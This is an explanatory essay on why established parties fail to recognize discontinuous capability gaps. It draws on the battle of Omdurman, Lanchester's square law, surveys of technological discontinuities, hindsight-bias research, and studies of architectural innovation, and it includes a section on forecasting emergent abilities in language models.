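# Why incumbents fail to recognize a discontinuous capability gap until it is too late

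## What it means to miss a capability gap

A capability gap is a difference in ability between two parties that is large enough to decide a contest between them. States, armies and firms have often had evidence that a rival had opened such a gap, but misjudged it until it was too late to respond. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar problem because they too must judge abilities they cannot fully observe.

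The battle of Omdurman shows what a decisive gap looks like. On 2 September 1898 an Anglo-Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener met the army of the Mahdist state, which had ruled Sudan since the 1880s, on a plain beside the Nile. Kitchener had 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers, according to British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman*, with 44 guns and 20 Maxim machine guns on land and more on ten river steamers. The Mahdist ruler, Abdallahi ibn Muhammad, known as the Khalifa, brought 52,000 men, most of whom carried spears, swords or outdated rifles. Within five hours more than 9,000 of them were dead, a figure from *The Battle of Omdurman, 1898* by Winston Churchill, who fought there as a young cavalry officer. Kitchener's army, half the size, had 48 dead and 434 wounded, according to EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman*, which is fewer than one death for every 180 on the Mahdist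 side.

The Khalifa had chosen to attack across open ground in daylight, and Churchill reports why. The Mahdists had won all their earlier victories over Egyptian armies by attacking, and in their recent defeats they had stood on the defensive. The inference was not a stupid one. At the Atbara river, five months earlier, a Mahdist force of about 15,000 had stood on the defensive against an army of similar size and lost at least 2,000 dead, while fewer than 100 died on the other side. The Khalifa took from such defeats a lesson about attack and defence. Someone who took from them a lesson about firepower would have avoided the open plain at all costs, and Churchill, scouting at dawn, had ruled out a daylight attack as absurd. (Churchill wrote from the winning side, and had the Khalifa's thoughts at second hand.)

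In this contest the Khalifa was the incumbent, the established party whose position depends on judging others' abilities correctly. An incumbent can be a state, an army, a firm or a group that oversees AI systems. Kitchener's army was the challenger, the party or system whose abilities the incumbent has to judge. These roles don't depend on size or wealth, and a challenger can be the army of a world empire, as Kitchener's was.

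A frame of evaluation is the set of measures, categories and comparisons an incumbent uses to judge a challenger. The Khalifa's frame included numbers of men and the record of attack and defence, but it seems not to have included the range of a rifle. The day before the battle, Churchill saw Mahdist horsemen ride carelessly towards the cavalry, which opened fire at 800 yards and hit two of them. The others dismounted, looked at the fallen men, picked up one and rode on no faster than before.

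A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies, measures the size of the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new device now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Its size depends on the metric. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive, but they did not clearly improve on older explosives in energy per unit of cost.

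A capability gap can open without a discontinuity. AI Impacts found no discontinuity in firing rate when breech-loading rifles arrived, because other guns already fired about as fast. An army with neither breech-loaders nor those other guns would still have noticed a large difference. Steady progress on one side can be enough to create a gap, especially when a modest lead in strength produces very lopsided losses, as it does in Lanchester's law, a simple model of attrition in battle.

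### Four kinds of failure

Accounts of disasters tend to run together four failures that call for different remedies, and Omdurman can illustrate all of them.

Sometimes the incumbent had no evidence of the gap. On the night before the Battle of Omdurman, a searchlight from the gunboats swept the Mahdist camp. In Churchill's account, which sounds embellished, the Khalifa whispered to one of his commanders, asking what the strange thing was. If he had never seen or heard of a searchlight, nobody can fault him for leaving it out of his plans.

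Sometimes evidence existed and the incumbent misread it, as the Khalifa did with the losses at the Atbara.

An incumbent can also recognize the gap and fail to act on it. Suppose the Khalifa had fully understood Kitchener's firepower but marched onto the plain anyway, because a prophecy favoured a battle there or because he feared that his army would desert if he withdrew. (Nearly 6,000 men did desert in the two nights before the battle.) He would then have judged the enemy correctly but responded badly.

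A side that recognizes a capability gap may still have no effective response to it. The Khalifa could have attacked at night, which Kitchener's officers dreaded because their troops could open fire only at 400 yards in the dark. Churchill thought that such an attack might have cost the British-led army 3,000 men and would still have failed. The Khalifa could also have retreated into the desert, but British-led forces hunted him down and killed him there the following year. If Churchill was right, perfect recognition of the gap would have changed the number of dead and perhaps the date of the defeat.

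Only the misreading of evidence is a failure to recognize, and it is the subject here. The other failures matter mainly because a careless account can mistake them for it. In West's summary in *Best In Brief*, Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman make a similar distinction, dividing the handling of foreseeable surprises into recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. Mobilisation is plainly part of the response. Prioritisation is harder to place, because a leader who ranks a threat low may have accepted that the gap was real but preferred other business, or may never have believed in its size. A historian usually needs letters, minutes or orders from the time to decide which.

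### When recognition comes too late

Two delays decide whether an incumbent acts in time. Recognition lag is the time between the first available evidence of a gap and the incumbent's acceptance that it exists. Response time is the time the incumbent needs, once it accepts the gap, to do something effective about it. Recognition comes too late when

recognition lag + response time > time left before the gap becomes decisive,

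where the time left runs from the first available evidence.

Suppose this evidence appears when a challenger has one eighth of the decisive level of ability, and that ability doubles every 4 months. The challenger will reach the decisive level after three doublings, or 12 months. If the incumbent takes 6 months to accept the gap and another 9 to respond, its response will come after 15 months, 3 months too late.

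The incumbent accepts the gap in month 6, when the challenger has reached only about 35% of the decisive level. Nothing looks lost yet, but it is already too late to respond. The incumbent had to accept the gap by month 3, when the challenger was at about 21%. That 21% depends only on the response time and the doubling time (here it is 2 to the power of −9/4), so an incumbent that knows both can work out in advance how early it must accept the gap. The slower its response, the further the challenger will be from the decisive level on the last day when acceptance can help.

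The margin is also sensitive to small errors. If the challenger doubles every 3 months instead of every 4, only 9 months are left. The response takes all 9, so any delay in recognizing the gap makes it too late. If the incumbent underrates the challenger by a factor of two, putting its ability at one eighth of the decisive level when it is already at one quarter, the incumbent has 4 fewer months than it thinks. This arithmetic assumes steady doubling and a fixed decisive level, and neither assumption holds in real contests. The incumbent's own progress can raise the decisive level and give it more time, while a discontinuous jump in the challenger's ability can remove months at once.

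One way to distinguish these failures is to ask whether the incumbent could have responded in time if it had recognized the gap immediately. If the response alone would have taken longer than the time available, no answer was possible. This includes cases where the first evidence arrived with the defeat itself. If there was time to respond, but the delay in recognizing the gap used up too much of it, the incumbent failed to recognize the gap. If it accepted the gap early enough but then delayed acting, it failed to respond.

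Applying the test to a real case requires judging when the first clear evidence appeared. Kitchener beat the Mahdists at Ferkeh in June 1896, 27 months before Omdurman. If that was the first clear evidence, the Khalifa seems slow to have responded. But Kitchener outnumbered the Mahdists there by more than two to one and took them by surprise, which could explain the defeat without any difference in weapons. If the first clear evidence came at the Atbara, the Khalifa had less than five months before Omdurman, hardly enough time to acquire modern artillery and train men to use it.

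### Hindsight and the choice of cases

People who know how a campaign ended find it easy to pick out the battle that should have warned the loser. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted as a classic in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing the outcome distorts judgment. He gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, and four possible outcomes. One group was not told which outcome had occurred. For each of the other four groups, the passage ended with a sentence naming a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups received a false report. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the passage.

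In all 24 comparisons across six versions of Fischhoff's experiment, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely than uninformed students did. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. In one group, the uninformed students gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57%.

The students also judged the evidence differently depending on which outcome they believed, which matters more for the study of missed warnings. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one of the Gurkha groups, students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. A historian of Omdurman looking for signals that the Khalifa ignored could be influenced in the same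 way.

Fischhoff granted that learning an outcome ought to change one's estimate, since outcomes carry information. That does not explain the results of his two further experiments, which asked students only to judge how the outcome would have seemed without that knowledge. In one, students who had read an outcome were told to answer as they would have without knowing it. The instruction had almost no effect. They still rated the outcome 9.2 points higher than uninformed students had, and their ratings were higher in 13 of 16 cases. In the other, students who knew the outcome had to guess the answers of fellow students who did not, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

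Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 papers on the bias, which has been found in judgments of medical diagnoses, labour disputes and terrorist attacks, among the young and the old, and in many countries. Replications of Fischhoff's own design have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations). In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the experiment on ignoring the outcome with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, though pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, also looked at depressive symptoms, and its result is worded almost identically, so the two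 may rest on a single sample. On the whole of this evidence, the bias is real, but its size in any particular historical judgment is unknown.

Hindsight bias makes people judge their predecessors unfairly, and it can also keep them from improving their own foresight. Fischhoff argued that people who underestimate how surprising the past was see little reason to change how they anticipate the future. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on his 1975 paper, describes the extreme case, in which people who see no surprises in the past go on to face many in the future.

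The choice of cases is a separate weakness, which careful reading of the documents does not fix. Missed gaps become famous because they end in catastrophe. Incumbents who saw a gap in time make duller stories, as do warnings of gaps that did not exist and rivals who were rightly dismissed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a historian finds an ignored warning in 18 of 20 famous failures, and that ignored warnings also turn up in 90 of 100 cases where no gap existed. The famous failures alone would make ignored warnings look like a cause, but the rate is 90% in both groups, so an ignored warning is no evidence of whether a gap exists.

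AI Impacts found at least one large, clear discontinuity in 12 of the 38 technological trends it examined (32%). Its researchers had picked those trends because they expected discontinuities in them, so they offer the figure only as a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are in trends generally.

A fair comparison would start with a list of rivalries chosen without regard to how they ended, such as every new weapon that a given army assessed over fifty years. The list would include false alarms and correct dismissals. The people judging the evidence would see only documents from before the outcome and would not be told the outcome, because Fischhoff's students could not disregard a known outcome even when he asked them to. They would record separately when evidence first appeared, when the incumbent accepted it and when a response took effect. Few historical cases meet these conditions.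 They can show how a misjudgment came about, often in detail, but they are a poor guide to how often incumbents misjudge.

At Omdurman, the missing comparisons were between Kitchener's army and the forces the Mahdists had already beaten. In 1883 the Mahdists destroyed an Egyptian force under the British officer William Hicks, and in 1885 they took Khartoum from General Charles Gordon and killed the garrison. Their confidence in the attack proved correct both times, and some of the riflemen who had helped destroy Hicks's force later advanced on Kitchener.

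## How gradual improvement turns into a sudden gap

The Mahdists defeated Hicks, then lost at Omdurman only fifteen years later. Steady improvement can produce a reversal that large, even without a leap in weapons or training. Because a battle has a winner and a loser, a challenger can improve for years and still lose, then win after one more small improvement. Lanchester's square law shows how. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked it out at the start of the First World War to describe fighting between aircraft.

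### The threshold in Lanchester's law

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the law in a few lines. A red army has R fighters and a green army has G. In each unit of time, every green fighter puts g reds out of action and every red fighter puts r greens out of action. Each army therefore shrinks at a rate that depends on the size of the other:

dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

Dividing the second equation by the first eliminates time and leaves gG dG = rR dR. Integrating both sides gives

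gG² − rR² = constant.

Green's fighting strength is gG², its effectiveness per fighter times the square of its numbers, and red's is rR². As the battle goes on, both strengths fall by equal amounts, so the army that starts with more strength still has fighters when the other has none. Numbers are squared because a bigger army kills faster and loses a smaller share of itself with each death.

Suppose 200 fighters face 1,000 opponents, and each of the 200 is e times as effective as an opponent. The 200 have a strength of 200² × e, or 40,000e, and their opponents have a strength of 1,000², or 1,000,000, so the two sides are equal when e is 25. When e is 16, the 200 have a strength of 640,000. They all die, and the square root of the remaining 360,000 gives 600 surviving opponents. When e is 36, the 200 have a strength of 1,440,000, so they have 440,000 left after killing all 1,000 opponents.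 Dividing that by 36 and taking the square root gives about 110 surviving fighters.

| Effectiveness of each of the 200 (opponent = 1) | Survivors of the 200 | Survivors of the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 980 |
| 4 | 0 | 917 |
| 9 | 0 | 800 |
| 16 | 0 | 600 |
| 24 | 0 | 200 |
| 26 | 39 | 0 |
| 36 | 111 | 0 |
| 100 | 173 | 0 |

An 8% improvement in the smaller side's effectiveness, from 24 to 26, turns total defeat into total victory. If effectiveness doubles every two years, the smaller side takes a little over nine years to go from 1 to 25, but less than three months to go from 24 to 26.

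An incumbent that judges the challenger by who wins would see nine years of victories, even as its own casualties grew. The larger army loses 20 fighters when the sides are equally effective, 83 when the challenger is 4 times as effective, 200 at 9 times and 400 at 16 times. Far from the threshold, its losses rise almost in proportion to the challenger's effectiveness. These losses are a gradual warning, but an army that keeps winning may have little reason to look for it.

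Tactics can reduce the advantage in effectiveness that a smaller force needs to win. MacKay shows that splitting an army into N equal parts and fighting them one after another divides its strength by N. If the 200 can fight the 1,000 in five separate groups of 200, they need to be only 5 times as effective, not 25. An incumbent that correctly judged the challenger's weapons to be 10 times as effective as its own, but relied on its larger numbers for safety, would then lose.

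### How well the law fits real battles

The square law assumes that every fighter can see and hit any enemy, and that fire shifts at once from the dead to the living. It also assumes constant effectiveness, no reinforcements and no one running away. The first assumption failed at Omdurman, because men with spears could not hit an enemy 800 yards away. The Khalifa's army was about twice the size of Kitchener's, so under the square law Kitchener's men would have needed to be only about four times as effective per man to match it.

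Armies that fire into an area without picking targets follow a linear law, in which strength is proportional to numbers instead of their square. Lanchester thought that hand-to-hand fighting worked this way too. The 200 would then need to be only 5 times as effective. The linear law also has a threshold, but results close to it are less lopsided. When the smaller side has 96% of the effectiveness it needs, 4% of the larger army survives, compared with 20% under the square law. MacKay argues that the linear law may better describe the early stages of a fight between a few very effective fighters and a crowd. The few always have targets, but the crowd cannot all attack at once. An incumbent that relied on the square law in such a fight would overestimate how much its numbers protected it.

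Recorded battles give the square law little support. The best case is Iwo Jima in 1945, where J. H. Engel fitted the law to daily counts of American troops. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022) repeated the fit and found that the law accounted for 99% of the variation in those counts. But a wide range of other formulas also passed 99%, the linear law reached 90%, and a rule in which an army's losses depend only on its own size reached 94%. The only usable Japanese figures are 21,500 men at the start and almost none at the end, so the daily Japanese numbers had to be calculated from the model being tested.

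The fit is worse for other battles. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the basic laws fitted either battle well and that none consistently beat the others. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, rejected both the square and the linear law for the Ardennes. Hartley and Helmbold (1995) could fit the square law to the Inchon-Seoul campaign of the Korean War only by splitting it into three shorter battles, and a constant casualty rate in each fitted just as well. In *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), the Dupuy Institute counts nine tests on its data, none of which established the square law. According to Horwood, MacKay and Price, even air combat, which Lanchester had in mind, does not follow it. MacKay argues that the law fits poorly because it describes continuous slaughter,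 in which nobody keeps good records, while the battles with good records tend to be strings of small engagements.

The figure of 25 is therefore unreliable for estimating a real army's prospects. The existence of a threshold is much more reliable than the formula, because any fight to the finish between two strengths has one, however those strengths are determined.

### Progress that a record does not register

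Technologies can cross thresholds even without an enemy. Until the end of the First World War, ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Grace (2020) calculates in *Discontinuous progress in history* that, with enough range, the aircraft would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But early aircraft flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. For 16 years aircraft became faster and flew further without changing the record for crossing the Atlantic. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, at around four times the average speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimates that the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean jumped by the equivalent of 351 years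 of progress at the earlier rate.

Long-range missiles made an even sharper jump almost unavoidable. A ballistic missile flies without power for most of its journey, so its range depends on its speed when the engines stop. Grace estimates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, so the first missile able to cross was bound to break the record by a huge margin. When the Soviet R-7 first flew successfully in 1957, the shortest time for delivering a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

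Grace points out that someone who tracked rocket speed separately could have forecast this jump. Rocket speed was rising faster than aircraft speed, and simple physics gave the speed a rocket needed to reach another continent. Someone who looked only at crossing times would have had no such warning.

### How often technologies jump

To find out how common such jumps are, Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have made one, some submitted for a cash bounty, and looked for measures with usable historical data. At each data point, a researcher decided whether earlier progress looked linear or exponential, then calculated how many years of progress at the earlier trend any jump represented. A jump of more than 10 years counted as a discontinuity, and one of more than 100 years as a large discontinuity. The researchers called a discontinuity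 "robust" if it clearly departed from an established trend, since a surprising point in sparse or noisy data may mean little.

The 38 trends contained 88 discontinuities. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Only ten events produced those 14, because one event can break several records:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s about five times as heavy as any before it
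- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range gun of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at over 90 kelvin

Four of the ten discontinuities involved speed across the Atlantic. Trends in particular features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, including those that were not robust, while other trends averaged 0.7. The strength of chess programs, the energy of particle accelerators and the capacity of communication cables all rose fairly smoothly. AlexNet, a neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend.

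Few of the ten events opened a capability gap that could decide a contest. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds, and its owners lost money for years before selling it. The Germans built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, and it was a poor weapon against any target smaller than a city. Grace suspects that a gun like it had been feasible for some time, but nobody had thought it worth building. A record can jump because somebody decides to pursue it, even if what engineers can do has changed little.

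The annual rate of large, robust discontinuities is a more useful base rate for an incumbent than the share of trends that had one (32%), because the trends cover very different lengths of time. The average was 0.001 per trend per year, which would give an incumbent watching a single measure a 2% chance of seeing one in twenty years. An incumbent whose position depended on fifty such measures should expect about one over the same period.

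Apart from the selection of trends, both figures may be too high for technology in general because some categories are broad, according to a comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an essay with its own list of candidates. Robotics, for example, contains many technologies, and the whole category counts as discontinuous if any one of them jumps. But the researchers may also have missed some jumps, because they studied some trends for only part of their history.

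The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead when measured against the steeper growth curve of the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison.

Fifteen of the trends in the survey had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the new ceramic and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, an incumbent that has just been surprised should expect further fast progress and less time to respond than the old trend would suggest.

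### The dispute over sudden abilities in language models

Researchers who study language models, the AI systems that learn by predicting text, argued for a long time over whether the jumps they saw were real. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In their working definition, quoted in *Emergence* (2025), a model does no better than chance at a task until it reaches a certain scale, and then does much better. Multi-step reasoning was one example. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models' performance.

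Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage created by the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument, many of the tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. When researchers looked instead at the probability a model gave to each piece of the correct answer, the same models improved smoothly and predictably with scale.

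If a problem takes 50 steps and all of them must be right, a model that gets each step right with probability 0.90 solves the whole problem with probability 0.90⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never goes back to repair one. If the error rate per step then halves every year, the share of such problems the model solves rises to about 8% after one year, 28% after two and 53% after three.

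Below that range, a test that scores only complete answers can barely distinguish a better model from a worse one. On 100 such problems, a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.80 would almost certainly score zero, and one at 0.90 would still score zero about 60% of the time, so halving the error rate would probably not change the score. Marking individual steps would reveal the improvement, with about 4,500 of the 5,000 steps correct instead of 4,000. Casualty lists can likewise show a change that the record of battles won and lost does not.

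Schaeffer and colleagues were right that steady improvement can underlie a sudden jump, which helps with forecasting, but the jump can still matter in practice. One false step invalidates a proof, and one broken line can stop a program from running. Someone who needs a complete 50-step answer would need about 194 attempts on average from a model with 90% accuracy per step, but fewer than two from a model with 99%. If an expert has to spend a day checking each attempt, the first model is useless and the second is well worth using, although accuracy per step has risen by only a tenth.

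The consequences of a failed attempt therefore affect how abrupt the change is in practice. Where a computer can check answers quickly and easily, making 194 attempts may be feasible, so the model becomes useful earlier. Where one failed attempt gives an intruder away or ruins an experiment, the model is of little use until it is very reliable, and its usefulness then rises quickly. For some tasks, the jump exists only in the test scores. A translation with one clumsy word is still usable, but a test that gives it no credit will show a leap that readers don't experience.

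An evaluator needs both kinds of measure. The smooth one shows how fast a system is approaching the threshold, but not where the threshold lies. Finding the threshold requires knowing how many steps the dangerous or valuable task takes and how many errors a system can make and still complete it.

### Predicting the jump

Later research has made some jumps more predictable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work from 2025 reporting that, when researchers control how they train their models, accuracy on tasks often follows a simple curve as the amount of computation grows. Models in general use follow such curves much less closely. Developers train them further after they have learned to predict text, which can bring out latent abilities, so models trained with similar amounts of computation can perform very differently. *Neural Neural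 Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliably predicting performance on particular tasks as a challenge.

Latent abilities also complicate the original dispute. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Snell and colleagues that extra training on a task can unlock abilities in smaller models that had seemed to lack them. In such cases the ability was already within reach before the test score jumped, but the test had failed to draw it out.

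A more ambitious approach is to look inside a model for the components an ability requires. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that were identical except for their random starting points. Each abruptly learned to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. This skill depends on a simpler component, which links each word or symbol to the one before it. Howe measured when that component formed and used that timing to forecast when the skill would appear.

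The forecasts ranked the 30 models almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.977, and gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the training run. The best rule based on the model's overall prediction error ranked them equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, by which time the jump had already begun. Early traces of the copying behaviour did not help predict its timing. Howe then applied the forecasting rule, unchanged, to new models. The skill appeared within the forecast interval in all ten models of a wider design and in nine of ten that learned a different artificial language.

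Howe also tried to make the method fail by using a language in which linking neighbouring symbols was useful for its own sake. The component formed there even in models that Howe had prevented from learning to copy, and all ten set off false alarms. In the same test, an alarm that required both the component and an early trace of the behaviour gave no false alarms. The length of the warning also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. Halving it made the gap between the component and the skill 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the jump, so its timing could still support a forecast.

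These were small models, and Howe already knew which component to look for, which is impossible with an ability nobody has thought of. Changes in training methods can also make forecasts less useful. Howe's earlier experiments studied networks that memorise their training examples and much later suddenly learn to handle new ones. The forecasting method that best avoided false alarms gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning under familiar conditions, but its warning time fell sharply when the training method changed. A simpler probe of what the network had learned kept working after the change, but it was more prone to false alarms.

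## Judging a new technology by the measures of the old one

Howe could forecast a jump only after choosing the right component to measure. Every evaluation involves such a choice, and an incumbent that chooses badly can measure carefully and still miss a capability gap. In 1949, psychologists produced a small version of this failure with playing cards.

### Red spades and black hearts

In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe through a tachistoscope, a device that displays a picture for a precisely timed fraction of a second. They had reversed the colour of some cards with poster paint, so that a six of spades was red or a four of hearts black. Each student saw five cards, one to four of them altered. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to one second,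 and after each showing the student reported everything they had seen. Two correct answers in a row counted as recognition.

The students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognize an ordinary card and 114 to recognize an altered one. By 350 milliseconds they had recognized every ordinary card. At a full second they were still getting about 10% of the altered cards wrong.

All but one of the 28 students at some point mistook an altered card for a normal one, confidently reporting a red six of spades as an ordinary six of spades or as the six of hearts. Half of the students saw in-between colours on the red spades and clubs, such as purple, brown or olive drab. Sixteen became confused, which never happened with the ordinary cards, and one of these, after looking at a red spade for 300 milliseconds, was no longer sure what a spade looked like.

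Students had trouble giving up a wrong answer once part of the card had confirmed it. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Six students who were still mistaking hearts for spades, or spades for hearts, noticed that the symbols looked upside down, because the two suits point in opposite directions. Four of the six went on to recognize the card, but the other two never did, despite this clue.

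Practice on ordinary cards did not help. Students who saw an altered card first needed 360 milliseconds to recognize it, and those who had already seen ordinary cards needed 420, a difference that could be due to chance. After one altered card, the time for the next fell to 230 milliseconds, and after two or three, to 84. These averages and the overall figure of 114 milliseconds cannot all be simple means of the same trials, because any one student's altered cards would then average at least 189. The direction of the change is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

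Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist seeing what they do not expect, but that interpretation is in doubt. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity* lists a single replication, by Horner and Tung in 2011. Its results were mixed, and Horner and Tung considered them inconsistent with resistance. People may instead need more information to identify something as improbable as a red spade, which would be sensible.

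### How a firm comes to mirror its product

A firm's engineers can study a rival's machine for weeks and still miss what is new about it. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, looked for the explanation in how firms organize their knowledge. They distinguished knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of its architecture, meaning how the components work together.

"Architectural Innovation" (Henderson and Clark, 1990) uses the example of a company that makes large ceiling fans. For that company, a better blade or a stronger motor is an incremental innovation. Central air conditioning is a radical innovation because it connects new components in new ways. A modular innovation changes a component's basic design but not how the components connect, as when a digital telephone dial replaces an analogue one. A portable fan is an architectural innovation. It still has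 a blade, a motor and a housing, each based on the same science as before. But the motor now sits in the room beside the blade, and the weight of the housing limits both.

Firms in a young industry experiment with product architecture. Early cars had petrol, steam or electric engines, and some had tillers instead of steering wheels. Eventually one arrangement becomes standard, and engineers stop reconsidering it for each new model. Firms then compete by improving components. Their knowledge of how the components fit together no longer changes, so they stop discussing it and build it into their routines.

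Some of this knowledge ends up in the firm's communication channels. The fan maker sets up a blade group and a motor group and has them meet every week, because blades and motors affect each other. Some of it becomes a filter on information. The control designers learn that they need to know the motor's power but not what it is made of, so they stop asking about materials. The rest is in the engineers' problem-solving habits. If they have always made fans quieter by adjusting the motor and the housing, they look there first.

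These routines save a lot of time, and people come to follow them without thinking. One carmaker in the 1970s used its traditional methods to design a bonnet in a new, thinner steel, and the bonnet vibrated with the engine. The engineers found that the old methods had worked well with the old steel, though no one knew quite why.

Every part of a portable fan looks familiar to a company that already makes fans. Its blade and motor groups keep meeting, but they may be discussing the wrong things, and they have learned to ignore information about the interactions between parts that now matter. A radical innovation, such as an air conditioner, is easier to recognize because it is obviously not a fan.

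Henderson and Clark distinguished the problem of understanding a new architecture, which lengthens the recognition lag, from the later problem of learning to build it. A firm must do that learning with departments and habits designed for the old product, which lengthens its response time.

### "Merely a copy"

In "Architectural Innovation" (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark tested their theory on the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that hold a patterned mask over a silicon wafer and shine light through it to print a circuit. They collected costs and sales for every development project from 1962 to 1986, interviewed more than a hundred people, and sent the histories back to participants for correction. The basic optical technology hardly changed, but the architecture, or the way the components fit together, changed four times, and each time a different firm took the lead.

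| Type of aligner | Leading firm and its share of sales | The same firm's share of the next type |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt, 44% | none listed |
| Proximity | Canon, 67% | 21% |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | 10% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | 12% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | – |

(The shares are of all sales up to 1986, when the second-generation steppers were still new.)

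Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. In these machines the mask touched the wafer, which could damage the mask and contaminate the wafer. A proximity aligner avoids this by holding the mask slightly above the wafer, but the gap must be exact and even. Contact aligners also had a mechanism for setting a gap, but operators used it only while lining up the mask, so its precision hardly mattered. Kasper modified this mechanism slightly and in 1973 began selling a contact aligner that could also work in proximity mode. Nearly half the aligners it sold from 1974 onwards had the feature, but customers rarely used it.

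Customers complained that the gap was inaccurate. Kasper blamed much of this on errors in processing the wafers, which had been the main cause of problems with its contact machines. It spent little time on the gap mechanism. Canon then released a proximity aligner with a redesigned mechanism. A team at Kasper assessed it by the criteria the firm used for its own machines and called it "merely a copy". The team overlooked the redesign, which was Canon's main advance, because setting the gap precisely had never been important in a contact aligner. Kasper's sales declined until it left the industry in 1981.

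Kasper's engineers were experts in the field and had Canon's machine to examine, so this was a clear failure to recognize a better technology. It is less clear how much that failure contributed to the firm's collapse, because Kasper also had trouble with automatic alignment and high-volume manufacturing, and its top management changed several times in the late 1970s. At Perkin-Elmer, engineers correctly forecast how each component of the rival stepper would improve, but did not see that better lenses and better light-sensitive coatings together would give it a decisive advantage. GCA's failure was mostly a failure to respond. Like Kasper, it first called its rival's machine a copy. It later accepted that Nikon's stepper was a threat but still could not match it, because its engineers were organized by component and few of them were responsible for how the components interacted.

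The interviews took place in 1987 and 1988, when everyone knew who had won, so Fischhoff's results apply to them. People who remember the verdict on Canon's machine may have forgotten similar verdicts on machines that really were copies.

### Disk drives and the customers who wanted capacity

The engineers at Kasper applied their own criteria, but Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School argued that a firm's best customers can impose theirs. *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993), his history of computer disk drives, describes leading firms that ignored one new market after another because they were working hard on the components their main customers needed. He turned this into a general theory of disruptive innovation in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997).

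Disk drives shrank from 14 inches across to 8, then to 5.25 and 3.5. Mainframe makers bought 14-inch drives and judged them mainly by how much data they held. The smaller drives were inferior by that measure, but an 8-inch drive suited a minicomputer, a 5.25-inch drive a desktop computer and a 3.5-inch drive a laptop. In Christensen's account, new entrants led the industry into each of these smaller sizes. Control Data, an established maker of 14-inch drives, failed to win minicomputer makers as customers. Seagate, which had built its business on 5.25-inch drives for desktops, later failed for several years to sell 3.5-inch drives to laptop makers. Shortform's *Case Studies in Innovation*, a summary of Christensen's book, describes an exception at the next size down, 2.5 inches, where the established firm Conner competed successfully against the entrant Prairietek because the laptop makers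 who already bought from Conner wanted the smaller drives.

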